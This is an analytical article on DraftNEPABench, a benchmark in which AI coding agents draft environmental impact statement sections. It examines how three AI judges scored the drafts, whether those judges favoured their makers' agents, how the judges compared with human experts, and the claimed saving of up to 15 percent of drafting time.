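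The agents' command histories would show whether an agent had opened the published EIS. Comparing the wording of the drafts with the published text would not settle this, because an agent that had not opened the EIS could still write very similar sentences by drawing on the Department's 2015 statement, as the original drafters did.

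## How AI judges scored the drafts

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each graded every draft five times, because a language model may give the same text a 3 one time and a 4 the next. That made 15 gradings for each of the 3,060 drafts, or 45,900 in total.

### How 15 gradings become one score

Acharya and colleagues first average each judge's five gradings of a draft, then average the three judges. Here is an invented example for one criterion, the description of Technical Area 55 in a Los Alamos draft:

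| Judge | Five gradings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3, 3, 4, 3, 3 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4, 4, 4, 3, 4 | 3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3, 4, 3, 3, 4 | 3.4 |

The draft's score on this criterion is the average of 3.2, 3.8 and 3.4, which is about 3.47. The system's score for the task is the average score of its five drafts, and its published score is the average across all tasks.

Acharya and colleagues give no formula for combining the criteria into an overall score. The published figures fit an average over all the criteria in which accuracy counts for about half. A plain average of the four categories (accuracy, clarity, reference and structure) doesn't match, since it would give Claude Code 3.88 instead of the published 3.75. A system that wrote clear, tidy prose with the wrong facts would therefore score badly overall.

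Grading each draft 15 times evens out random variation, but it doesn't correct an error that a judge makes every time. It also adds no new tasks, so the results still depend on 102 sections from 22 statements.

The judges may not have been able to check the drafts against their sources. Acharya and colleagues say they gave the judges the rubric and the published section, but don't mention giving them the reference documents. Without those documents, a judge could not confirm a correct statement that the agency had left out, or check whether a cited report supported the sentence citing it. The reference score would then mostly measure whether citations were present, consistent and similar to the agency's own.

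### The combined scores

These are the averages across all three judges:

| System | Accuracy | Clarity | Reference | Structure | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 baseline | 1.90 | 4.11 | 3.04 | 1.63 | 2.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro baseline | 1.68 | 4.10 | 2.61 | 1.63 | 2.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 baseline | 1.72 | 4.02 | 2.71 | 1.46 | 2.22 |
| Codex CLI | 2.92 | 4.20 | 3.23 | 3.52 | 3.27 |
| Gemini CLI | 2.62 | 3.90 | 2.37 | 3.38 | 2.90 |
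| Claude Code | 3.47 | 4.54 | 3.64 | 3.88 | 3.75 |

Claude Code's average score is closest to 4 (mostly correct), while Codex CLI and Gemini CLI average near 3 (partly correct). The baselines average closer to 2 (incomplete or with several errors).

Accuracy was the agents' main weakness, and Acharya and colleagues call it the "primary bottleneck". Even Claude Code, the best agent, averaged only 3.47 for accuracy, with a spread of 0.94 either way. If that figure is a standard deviation, scores of 2.5 and 4.4 were both ordinary for Claude Code, so a user could not tell from the average how accurate a new draft was.

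The next table shows how much each model's scores changed when it ran inside its maker's agent instead of as a baseline.

| Change | Accuracy | Clarity | Reference | Structure | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to Codex CLI | +1.02 | +0.09 | +0.19 | +1.89 | +0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini CLI | +0.94 | −0.20 | −0.24 | +1.75 | +0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Code | +1.75 | +0.52 | +0.93 | +2.42 | +1.53 |

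Structure improved most for all three models, partly because the baselines scored so poorly on it. Accuracy improved second most, by about one point for two of the models and 1.75 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude was no better than Gemini 2.5 Pro as a baseline but gained more than twice as much from its agent.

The results for references are weaker than Acharya and colleagues suggest when they write that agents generally cited relevant information more appropriately. Claude Code beat its baseline on references under every judge. Codex CLI beat its baseline under the Gemini and Claude judges but not under GPT-5, which gave the agent 2.66 and the baseline 3.05. Gemini CLI did worse than its baseline under all three judges, with a combined reference score of 2.37 against the baseline's 2.61. Baselines could earn some credit easily here because the task instruction lists the references, and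 a model can cite them by name without having read much of them.

The clarity column should be the average of the three judges' clarity scores, but for all six systems it is 0.10 to 0.36 points higher than that average. For the baselines, it is higher than any of the three scores. For example, the judges gave the GPT-5 baseline 4.04, 3.95 and 3.46, but the column lists 4.11.

Recalculating from the three judges' scores changes one result, putting Gemini CLI's clarity score slightly above its baseline's (3.78 against 3.74) instead of 0.20 below. The reported scores for the other three categories are within 0.07 of the judges' averages, and the overall scores are within 0.01, so the problem seems limited to clarity.

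### The ranking of the agents

The overall scores from each judge were as follows:

| System | GPT-5 judge | Gemini judge | Claude judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 baseline | 2.52 | 2.43 | 2.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro baseline | 2.21 | 2.28 | 2.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 baseline | 2.33 | 2.20 | 2.13 |
| Codex CLI | 3.04 | 3.65 | 3.10 |
| Gemini CLI | 2.74 | 3.16 | 2.80 |
| Claude Code | 3.44 | 4.04 | 3.76 |

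Anthropic's Claude Code scored highest with every judge, including OpenAI's model, followed by Codex CLI and then Gemini CLI. Each judge's lowest score for an agent was higher than its highest score for a baseline. Claude Code's combined lead of 0.48 points over Codex CLI is probably too large to be due to chance, even allowing for the similarity of tasks from the same environmental impact statement.

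Neither partner's announcement includes this. OpenAI names only Codex CLI and GPT-5 in the text of its announcement, and PNNL's June press release refers to "AI coding agents" without naming any.

The agents might well rank differently on other work. In *ProjDevBench* (2026), a test of six coding agents on 20 programming projects, Codex with GPT-5 came first, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was better at following specifications. A DraftNEPABench task is largely a long list of specifications, which may partly explain why Claude Code did so well here.

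The judges agreed much less on how large the agents' advantage was. On average, the three agents scored higher than the three baselines by 0.72 points under the GPT-5 judge, 1.04 under the Claude judge and 1.31 under the Gemini judge. Gemini gave the highest scores of the three judges to agents, but not to baselines. A study using only GPT-5 as a judge would have ranked the agents in the same order as one using only Gemini, but found a little over half the advantage.

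### Did the judges favour their own makers?

Claude Code outscored Codex CLI by 0.40 points under the GPT-5 judge, 0.39 under the Gemini judge and 0.66 under the Claude judge. The extra quarter of a point under the Claude judge looks like favouritism, because AI judges often overrate text from their own model or related ones.

A judge from a strong family of models can look biased towards that family, because even an unbiased judge would prefer the better answers. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Who Judges Matters* that comparing a judge's scores for its own family with its scores for others isn't enough to test for bias. In a test with four families of open models, this measure of bias had a correlation of 0.95 with the families' strength.

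The better method is to compare how different judges assess text from the same model. Awuni and colleagues found that judges supported text from their own model family more than outside judges did in all four cases, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

The same idea works for DraftNEPABench, with an adjustment because some judges give higher scores than others. The table below shows each agent's score minus the average score the same judge gave the other two agents. The judge from the agent's own maker is in bold.

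| Agent | GPT-5 judge | Gemini judge | Claude judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | **−0.05** | +0.05 | −0.18 |
| Gemini CLI | −0.50 | **−0.69** | −0.63 |
| Claude Code | +0.55 | +0.64 | **+0.81** |

Only the Claude judge appears to have favoured its maker's agent. The GPT-5 judge's margin for Codex CLI was between those of the other two judges, and the Gemini judge gave Gemini CLI lower scores than the other two judges did.

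The Claude judge's larger margin for Claude Code over Codex CLI appears in all four categories. It might reflect a legitimate difference in scoring standards, but it is largest in accuracy, where such differences should matter least. Among the baselines, the GPT-5 and Gemini judges each favoured their own model by about 0.1 points, while the Claude judge hardly favoured its own at all.

From earlier evidence on two of these models, one would have expected the opposite for the agents. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among its 12 judges. It counted how often a judge passed an answer on a criterion the answer had failed, and compared how often this happened with the judge's own answers and with those of unrelated models.

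On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by people, GPT-5 made this mistake about 1.5 times as often for its own answers. It overrated itself by about 4 points compared with a group of judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no such bias there, but it was one of the five models whose majority vote served as the correct answer, which would hide some of any bias it had.

On programming problems, where running the code shows whether an answer is correct, both models favoured their own answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8 times as likely to pass its own wrong answers as wrong answers from unrelated models. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely, though 97 percent of all its verdicts were still right. A model's bias on one kind of text is evidently a poor predictor of its bias on another.

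Hiding the systems' names from the judges would have helped very little. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, hiding names removed only about 8 percent of the bias. Awuni and colleagues suggest this is because judges find text from their own family much easier to predict. Their judges gave each token of such text about twice the probability, and controlling for this reduced the family effect by 61 percent. A judge could therefore prefer familiar-sounding text without being told who wrote it.

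Averaging several judges helps more, but Pombal and colleagues found that it doesn't fully remove the bias. In DraftNEPABench, leaving out the Claude judge reduces Claude Code's lead over Codex CLI from 0.48 to about 0.40 but doesn't change the agents' order. Favouritism may have exaggerated Claude Code's lead, but it can't explain why OpenAI's and Google's models also ranked Claude Code first.

### Errors the judges may share

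Acharya and colleagues take the agreement among judges as a sign that the ranking reflects real ability. The agreement is reasonable evidence against favouritism, but weaker evidence against mistakes that all three judges make. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), different AI judges tended to misgrade the same texts, which may be why combining them did not improve the grading.

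The AI judges may share the mistake of favoring longer drafts. Awuni and colleagues list a preference for longer answers among the known biases of AI judges, and the human experts noticed that Claude Code's drafts were often wordier than the others. Some of the reward for length may be deserved, because longer drafts have more room for the facts that a rubric requires. Comparing drafts of similar length would help to separate bias from deserved credit, but Acharya and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

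The wording of the top grade could also affect the scores. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports that AI judges treat absolute grades, such as "Entirely accurate", differently from people. One judge seldom gave that grade where people often did, and on another scale several judges gave the top grade too readily. DraftNEPABench reserves a 5 for a "fully correct and complete" draft, so how the judges read those words may explain part of the gap between Claude Code's 3.47 for accuracy and a perfect 5.

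Long criteria are also easy to grade carelessly. The Los Alamos criterion on Technical Area 55 covers eight items, from acreage to the nearest offsite receptor, and a judge has to check all of them before giving a single score. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives examples of newer models failing at this kind of check. In one, the judge passed a table row that included the main conclusion but lacked other fields the rubric required. Judges also invented requirements that were not in the rubric.

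Outdated facts are another difficulty, since the AI judges were stricter with drafts that contained newer information than the published section. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether AI reviewers could spot a clause that was no longer in force when given both the old and new versions. One small model flagged 62 percent of the faulty answers but gave the right reason for only 33 percent. Another flagged 76 percent and gave the right reason for 24 percent. The automatic scoring of those reasons was unreliable, agreeing with a human checker on only 35 of 50 replies. Even so, the result suggests that a judge can detect that two texts differ without identifying which one is current.

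AI judges sometimes do well on long documents. In a comparison of AI-written research reports in *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a GPT-5.5 judge agreed with individual experts 68 percent of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 58 percent of the time. But in *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini passed the study's test for replacing a reviewer when it graded human-written answers and failed it when it graded AI-written ones. AI systems wrote every draft in DraftNEPABench, so a judge's success at grading human writing would be weak evidence that it can grade these drafts.

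### Harder tasks did not get lower scores

Averaged across the three judges, the agents' scores held steady or rose with the experts' difficulty ratings:

| Agent | Rating 1 | Rating 2 | Rating 3 | Rating 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | 3.15 | 3.19 | 3.35 | 3.42 |
| Gemini CLI | 2.79 | 2.80 | 2.98 | 3.11 |
| Claude Code | 3.61 | 3.64 | 3.86 | 3.93 |

Each agent scored about 0.3 points higher on the hardest tasks than on the easiest. This difference is small, and with groups of 17 and 22 tasks, it could easily depend on which tasks happened to be in each group. All three agents worked on the same tasks, so their similar results don't independently confirm the difference. It is safer to conclude that scores did not fall as tasks got harder than that they rose.

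The baselines' scores were flat or slightly lower on harder tasks. Acharya and colleagues suggest that the richer structure of complex tasks helped the agents. If so, the agents must have been better able to use it, because the baselines received the same instructions and did not benefit. This is plausible, since an agent can turn a detailed instruction into a plan and check the draft against it, but Acharya and colleagues did not test this, for example by shortening the instructions.

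The easier tasks may also have scored lower because they have more references on average. Most of these tasks describe a place, which can require dozens of specific facts that a judge can compare with the published section. A judge may find it harder to fault a general discussion of consequences or a statement of purpose. If so, the harder tasks scored higher partly because their weaknesses were less visible.

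The experts' impressions were that simpler sections, such as air quality, were more consistently suitable for drafting with an agent, while sections that needed analytical judgement varied more in quality. This also counts against the idea that complex sections are easier for agents.

The preprint's table of results by difficulty contains a second inconsistency. The Claude judge's scores for the GPT-5 baseline are identical to the GPT-5 judge's scores for the Claude baseline, and its scores for the Gemini baseline are identical to the Gemini judge's scores for the Claude baseline. The judge and the model being judged were probably swapped.

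The overall scores support this explanation. The four scores in the GPT-5 row, weighted by the number of tasks, average 2.33. That is the GPT-5 judge's overall score for the Claude baseline, whereas the Claude judge gave the GPT-5 baseline 2.27 overall. The agents' rows are not duplicates, and the Claude judge's row for Claude Code correctly averages 3.76. The mistake therefore doesn't affect the findings about agents, but the Claude judge's scores by difficulty are missing for two of the baselines.

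The abstract on the conference website contains no scores, so it doesn't show whether Acharya and colleagues corrected either inconsistency for the conference.

### Scores from 2025 models

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a rerun of DraftNEPABench with models released in 2026. PNNL's page about the benchmark and its June press release include no newer scores. The existing scores are for three commercial agents using 2025 models. Claude Code scored 3.47 for accuracy, but it is unclear whether newer models would have the same weakness on these tasks.

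PNNL has published the scripts for rerunning the test, but new scores may not be comparable with the old ones if newer models also replace the judges. On the same drafts, the Gemini judge scored the agents an average of 0.54 points higher than the GPT-5 judge did, a gap larger than Claude Code's lead over Codex CLI. A change of judge could therefore look like a large improvement in drafting or hide a real one.

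New judges would also need to be checked against people. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026) compared four AI judges of humanitarian situation reports, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, with human labels on about 100 items. All four reached the study's threshold of 0.7 for simple agreement, but only Gemini reached it after correcting for chance agreement. The most informative rerun would have the same judges grade both new drafts and a sample of the 2025 drafts, without telling them which were which.

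## How the experts' grades compared with the AI judges'

Three AI judges scored the drafts for all 102 tasks. Because the judges could agree with one another and still be wrong, Acharya and colleagues had human experts grade a sample of the drafts. The experts also ranked Claude Code first, but they reversed the AI judges' second and third places.

### Who graded which drafts

The sample covered 25 tasks, and the procedure was the same for each:

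1. For each agent, the team took the draft with the highest average score from the AI judges, out of the five that the agent had written.
2. It removed the agents' names from the three chosen drafts.
3. The expert who had written the task graded all three drafts with the rubric.
4. An external expert, who had not written the task, graded one of the three, picked at random.

Author experts graded 75 drafts, about one in 40 of the study's total. External experts graded 33, including eight additional drafts from the same tasks.

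Researchers normally avoid having people grade answers to their own questions. Acharya and colleagues did so because each section needed a grader with the right specialism, which the task's author had. They used the external grades to test whether the task authors were too generous or too harsh.

Experts didn't grade any drafts from the retrieval baselines, so the finding that agents write better drafts than those baselines comes only from the AI judges. The agents' drafts scored higher by an average of about one point out of five. Experts would be unlikely to have scored the baselines higher, but they might well have found a smaller or larger gap.

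### Why the best of five may flatter the agents

Suppose the AI judges score an agent's five drafts at 3.3, 3.4, 3.4, 3.5 and 3.9, and the expert sees only the draft that scored 3.9. An agency that runs the agent once could get any of the five, which average 3.5.

Part of the chosen draft's lead is luck, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to include an error in its favour. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) explains this effect in decisions from auctions to hiring. The expert grades the draft afresh, so this luck doesn't raise the expert's score. That score overstates the quality of an ordinary run only to the extent that the chosen draft really is better than the other four.

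That extent may be modest, because AI judges are not very good at this kind of choice. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5, one of DraftNEPABench's three judges, scored four chatbot answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest achieved only 21 percent of the improvement over random choice that perfect choices would have achieved. GPT-5 picked the best answer 31.6 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent expected by chance.

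GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all the answers, but much of that came from prompts where all four answers were good or all four were bad. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, and two-thirds of pairs got identical scores.

DraftNEPABench's judges probably chose better than this, since averaging 15 gradings over several criteria leaves few ties. But five drafts by one agent are likely to be more alike than Landesberg's answers, most of which came from different models or prompts, so there was less to gain from choosing well.

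Picking the best of five drafts also helps an inconsistent agent more than a consistent one. Gemini CLI's running times varied greatly, and if the quality of its drafts did too, its best draft would have been further above its average than Claude Code's was. Acharya and colleagues do not report how much the five drafts for a task differed.

The AI judges in the study chose the best draft by comparing each one with the published section. An agency could also run an agent five times, but it couldn't choose among the drafts this way for a new environmental impact statement, which has no published section yet.

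### The experts' scores

These are the average scores for the 25 tasks:

| Agent | Author experts | GPT-5 judge | Gemini judge | Claude judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 4.10 | 3.41 | 4.03 | 3.71 |
| Gemini CLI | 3.43 | 2.73 | 3.16 | 2.75 |
| Codex CLI | 3.19 | 3.05 | 3.65 | 3.06 |

Claude Code's 0.67-point lead in the experts' grades is unlikely to be due to chance. On the rubric's scale, its average draft was "mostly correct", while the other two agents' drafts were closer to "partially correct".

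Acharya and colleagues report "moderate to strong agreement in overall system ranking" between experts and judges. The two groups agreed on which of the three agents came first but disagreed on the order of the other two. All three AI judges scored Codex CLI above Gemini CLI, by 0.31 to 0.49 points, while the experts scored it 0.24 points below. Given how much the grades varied, a difference of 0.24 over 25 tasks could easily be chance, so the experts' grades don't show which agent deserves second place.

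The experts preferred Claude Code to Codex CLI by a wider margin than any of the AI judges did, including the Claude judge, which had appeared to favour its maker's agent. In this sample, the experts scored Claude Code 0.91 points higher, compared with 0.65 for the Claude judge, 0.38 for the Gemini judge and 0.36 for the GPT-5 judge. The Claude judge may still have been biased, but any such bias brought its margin closer to the experts'.

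The experts' scores by category are more surprising:

| Agent | Accuracy | Clarity | Reference | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 4.12 | 4.09 | 4.08 | 3.94 |
| Gemini CLI | 3.30 | 3.62 | 2.76 | 3.75 |
| Codex CLI | 3.06 | 3.18 | 3.22 | 3.43 |

The AI judges gave low marks for accuracy, but the experts gave Claude Code its highest marks in that category, though all four of its scores were close together. In the experts' grades, accuracy was the weakest category only for Codex CLI. Gemini CLI's weakest category was references, the only one where the experts scored it below Codex CLI.

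Clarity was the only category in which the experts scored all three agents lower than the AI judges had across the full benchmark. The gap was largest for Codex CLI, at about 0.9 points. An AI judge may give high marks to any grammatical, formal prose, even when someone who has written these documents for a living might find it hard to follow.

### Measuring the gap for a single draft

Average scores can match even when two graders disagree about every draft. To measure disagreement draft by draft, Acharya and colleagues use the mean absolute difference (MAD). They take it from Pires, Malaquias Junior and Nogueira (2025), in *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs*, a study that compares an AI judge with human examiners on the Brazilian bar exam. For *n* drafts that both an AI judge and an expert have graded:

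MAD = (|judge₁ − expert₁| + … + |judgeₙ − expertₙ|) / *n*

The vertical bars mean that only the size of each gap counts, not its direction. Here is an invented example with three drafts:

| Draft | AI judge | Expert | Judge minus expert | Size of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.2 | 4.0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 3.9 | 3.4 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 2.9 | 3.7 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Average | 3.33 | 3.70 | −0.37 | 0.70 |

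The MAD is 0.70. The fourth column averages −0.37, so the judge grades about a third of a point lower than the expert overall. This average is smaller in size than the MAD because the judge's high grade for draft B partly cancels its two low ones.

The MADs range from 0.54 points for the Gemini judge to 0.86 for the GPT-5 judge, both on Claude Code's drafts. These are large errors for a single draft. If an AI judge gives a draft 3.5 and the typical gap is 0.7, the expert's grade might be 2.8 or 4.2, so the draft could need serious repair or hardly any. Because the MAD is an average, some gaps were larger.

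A crude comparison shows that a judge's score reveals little about a single draft. The experts gave Codex CLI's drafts an average grade of 3.19, with a spread of 0.65. If that spread is a standard deviation, giving every draft 3.19 without reading it would produce a MAD of at most about 0.65. The GPT-5 judge's MAD was 0.67 and the Gemini judge's was 0.83. For each of the other two agents, the GPT-5 and Claude judges did worse than a constant guess of the experts' average, which brings the total to six of the nine pairings of judge and agent.

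This comparison is slightly unfair to the judges, because the lazy grader is given the experts' average in advance. Still, an agency shouldn't use one of these judges to decide which drafts a specialist doesn't need to review.

### Why a lean matters more for averages

Averaging over 25 drafts cuts the random part of a judge's error to about a fifth of its size for one draft, but it doesn't reduce a consistent bias. Adding judges reduces that bias only if their biases differ. In Arbuzov's model, twelve evaluators with very similar biases remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent ones.

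The next table gives each MAD, with the judge's lean in brackets. The leans come from subtracting the experts' average score from the judge's.

| Agent | GPT-5 judge | Gemini judge | Claude judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.86 (−0.69) | 0.54 (−0.07) | 0.79 (−0.39) |
| Gemini CLI | 0.84 (−0.70) | 0.71 (−0.27) | 0.85 (−0.68) |
| Codex CLI | 0.67 (−0.14) | 0.83 (+0.46) | 0.56 (−0.13) |

The Gemini judge's grades for individual Claude Code drafts often differed from the experts', but its errors nearly cancelled out, so its average of 4.03 was close to the experts' 4.10. The GPT-5 judge's errors on the same agent's drafts were almost all in the same direction, so grading more drafts would not have brought its average closer to the experts'.

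Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, prove a version of this for judges that mark answers right or wrong. They propose having people grade some of the same answers, measuring the judge's errors and correcting the average. In one of their examples, narrowing the uncertainty to a range of ten percentage points takes about 200 human-graded answers. DraftNEPABench has 25 per agent, so leans of 0.1 or 0.2 in the table could be chance, though 0.7 almost certainly isn't.

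A single correction for each judge would not be enough, because the GPT-5 judge graded Gemini CLI 0.70 points too low but Codex CLI only 0.14 too low. That difference alone was enough to reverse the experts' ranking of the two agents. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar problem on exam questions from multiple subjects. In biology, one AI judge was moderately good at telling right answers from wrong ones when Qwen 2.5 had written them, but barely better than chance when Gemma 3 had. Applying the same correction to both models in that subject could produce a confident result in the wrong direction.

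The judges' scores for the 25 tasks are almost identical to their averages for the whole benchmark. The GPT-5 judge, for instance, gave Claude Code 3.41 in the sample and 3.44 overall. If the sample scores were for the chosen drafts only, they should be higher, since the judges chose those drafts for their high scores. Perhaps the five drafts barely differed, or the 25 tasks were harder than average. Or perhaps the table gives the judges' average over all five drafts, while the experts graded only the best. In that case, the judges were less harsh than they appear, and the selection explains some of the gap between their scores and the experts'.

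### Who was stricter, and about what

The AI judges graded accuracy more strictly than the author experts did. One known reason is that the judges tended to mark down newer information, which the experts were told to accept.

This probably isn't the whole explanation. All three agents had web access, yet the experts' accuracy scores were about 0.65 points above the judges' benchmark-wide averages for Claude Code and Gemini CLI, but only 0.14 above for Codex CLI. Either Codex CLI used less new material, or the experts also gave credit for something else, such as a correct fact that the published section leaves out.

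External experts were also stricter than the authors on accuracy, but more lenient on structure and references. The two groups gave similar scores for clarity. Acharya and colleagues conclude that the authors did not inflate their scores overall, which seems fair. But accuracy matters most in an impact statement, so Claude Code's 4.12 may be a little generous. An author who knows the subject and the sources may recognise a fact that an outsider would mark as unsupported, or may read a vague sentence as saying what they hoped the agent would write.

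The external check is also small. It covered 33 drafts, or about 11 per agent, so it means little that the two groups agreed most on Claude Code and least on Codex CLI. Acharya and colleagues describe the agreement as moderate to strong but don't report the MAD between authors and external experts, which would have shown how much of the gap between AI judges and experts is ordinary disagreement between any two specialists.

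Human graders can differ widely from one another. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three trained examiners graded the same 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam. Calculated from the printed scores, the average gap between two examiners ranged from 0.8 to 2.2 points out of ten. On DraftNEPABench's scale, that is roughly 0.3 to 0.9 points, which covers the whole range of MADs between its AI judges and experts.

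Most of the examiners' disagreement came from a gap in the grading rules. Three answers reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law, and the rules did not specify how serious that omission was. One examiner gave these answers 1 or 2 points out of 10, and the other two gave them 6 to 8. Of 26 AI judges, 22 scored in or near the lenient range, and none read the rules as the strict examiner did. DraftNEPABench's rubrics have similar gaps. For example, the Los Alamos rubric lists eight items under Technical Area 55 without ranking them, so one expert might treat a missing acreage as minor and another as serious. If AI judges all resolve such questions the same way, they will agree with one another, but their agreement is not evidence that a given expert would agree with them.

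### What the experts thought of each agent

The experts' comments are informal notes from the grading, not a separate study, but they explain some things that the scores can't.

Gemini CLI followed the required outline, developed its points in a logical order and kept a professional tone. Its drafts often put data in the wrong place, were vague about geography and had faulty in-text citations. They also used generic NEPA language. A sentence such as "construction could temporarily disturb local wildlife" fits almost any project, but an agency needs to name the species and the location. The complaints about citations match the agent's low score for references.

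**Codex CLI** wrote concise drafts that usually had the right outline. Some were accurate and largely usable, but others had so many problems with data and citations that fixing them would have taken more work than writing the section without AI. The experts described its usefulness as highly variable, yet its overall grades varied less than Gemini CLI's, which suggests that a rubric score is a poor guide to how much editing a draft needs.

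Claude Code got the best comments as well as the best scores. The experts liked its logical subsections, clear transitions and readable introductions, and found that it generally used data, locations and references more correctly than the others. In several cases they judged its draft at least as good as the published section. That is impressive even for the best of five drafts, though a few of the published sections had faults. Claude Code still made occasional errors with data, and its drafts were often wordy, which is a practical problem because Congress limits the length of an EIS.

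Errors may be harder to catch in a polished draft than in a bad one. A specialist who has to rewrite half of a Codex CLI section will go back to the sources anyway, but someone reading a fluent Claude Code section has less reason to and is more likely to miss the occasional wrong figure.

### Which sections went better

Six of the 25 tasks shared a subject with another task in the sample, which let the experts compare drafts of similar sections. Several tasks, for example, covered visual resources. The comparison is rough because the projects, agencies and published sections differed in scope, detail and tone.

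The agents did best on descriptions of the present environment that needed little analysis. Acharya and colleagues give air quality as an example, especially with Claude Code. Such a description mostly reports measurements and whether an area meets the legal standards, so much of the task is finding the right tables. Quality varied more in sections where the agent had to combine data from several sources, refer to other parts of the statement or make an analytical judgement. All three agents sometimes produced sections that an expert could use after targeted edits, but they did so more reliably for air quality than for analysis.

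Acharya and colleagues don't report expert scores by section type, and averages from 25 tasks spread over so many subjects would mean little. The pattern is consistent with the agents' known tendency to misplace data, since a section that draws on more sources offers more chances to put a number in the wrong place. However, the AI judges scored complex tasks slightly higher, which doesn't fit the pattern.

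## The claimed saving of up to 15 percent of drafting time

In its announcement, OpenAI says that 19 experts found coding agents "have the potential" to speed up drafting by "as much as 1 to 5 hours per subsection", or up to roughly 15 percent of drafting time. PNNL repeats the sentence almost word for word in slides on the Department of Energy's website.

The wording is more cautious than a headline might suggest, because 15 percent is the upper end of a possible saving and the average could be well below that. "As much as 1 to 5 hours" is also an odd maximum, since it is a range.

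In PNNL's slides, the figure appears on the slide about WriteNEPA, PNNL's own drafting tool, although it applies to general-purpose coding agents. Someone skimming the slides could easily mistake it for a test result of WriteNEPA.

### Where the figure comes from

PNNL cites the benchmark paper next to the 15 percent figure, but Acharya and colleagues timed only the agents, not people doing the same drafting. The experts' difficulty ratings can't be converted into hours of human work either. The paper's only finding about whether AI saves people time is that some Codex CLI drafts would have taken more work to fix than to write without AI.

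The method doesn't seem to be published elsewhere either. The conference abstract by Acharya and colleagues has no result on time. Their dataset documentation lists each task's agency, length and difficulty, but no hours. PNNL says only, in its June press release, that the benchmark has "shown potential for speeding up workflows". No title in PNNL's *Resources and Publications*, which lists PermitAI's output through April 2026, suggests a study of time saved.

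The partners most likely got this figure by asking the experts for an estimate. The experts have drafted these documents for a living, so they are the right people to ask, but their answer would depend heavily on the question. An estimate based on the best-of-five drafts they graded would overstate the saving from an ordinary run. The estimate would also depend on which agent they had in mind. OpenAI names only Codex CLI in its text, and the experts gave that agent the lowest average grade, so an estimate for Claude Code might have been higher.

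It is also unclear whether the estimate accounts for the time spent writing the detailed instructions, which an agency would have to pay someone to write for every new section.

### What the hours imply

If both ends of the range represent a 15 percent saving, the original drafting times follow directly:

- 1 hour ÷ 0.15 ≈ 7 hours
- 5 hours ÷ 0.15 ≈ 33 hours

These times are believable. The average published section in the benchmark has 1,266 words, so drafting it in about 7 hours would mean writing about 190 words an hour, and in 33 hours about 38. Those rates are slow, but much of the time goes into reading technical reports. Some subsections may take longer, because 15 percent is the maximum saving. For example, if one hour saved were 5 percent of the drafting time, the subsection would take 20 hours.

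A 15 percent saving is a modest claim, which makes it easier to believe. Someone who used to spend 20 hours on a subsection would still spend 17, even though the agent wrote a full draft in about ten minutes. The experts may have expected checking and correcting to take nearly as long as writing, or they may have counted work that the agent doesn't do, such as settling questions with other specialists.

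The saving could also vary widely between subsections. If an agent saves 40 percent of the time on half the subsections and adds 10 percent on the other half, the average saving is 15 percent. An agency that knew where the agent helps could use it only there and save 20 percent. Judging by the experts' comments, the agent is most likely to save time on simple descriptions.

### From drafting time to the whole review

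Drafting is one part of a review. If it takes a share *s* of the total time, a 15 percent cut in drafting time shortens the review by a fraction 0.15 × *s*. There seems to be no published measurement of *s* for EISs, so the shares in this table are invented. The total is 26 months, the median for statements finished in 2024 according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025).

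| Drafting's share of the review | Cut in the whole review | Time saved out of 26 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | 12 days |
| 25% | 3.75% | 1 month |
| 50% | 7.5% | 2 months |
| 100% | 15% | 3.9 months |

The case in the last row is impossible, because a review always involves more than writing, but it shows the most time that could be saved. Even with that saving, the review would take 22 months.

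Figures from California give a rough idea of drafting's share of the total time. Caltrans, the state's transportation department, has taken over federal NEPA duties for many of its projects. For these projects, the median time from the notice of intent was 38.6 months to a draft EIS and 69.9 months to approval of the final one. The medians come from slightly different sets of projects (26 and 23), so the difference between them is only approximate, but a little under half of the time appears to pass after the draft is complete. The months before that include field studies as well as writing. Even if they were all writing, a 15 percent cut would save about six months out of 70, or 8 percent.

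Saving drafting hours also doesn't necessarily finish an EIS sooner, because specialists work on different sections at the same time and the finish date depends on the slowest section. If the noise specialist finishes three hours early while the groundwater specialist is waiting for spring well measurements, the EIS comes out on the same day as before.

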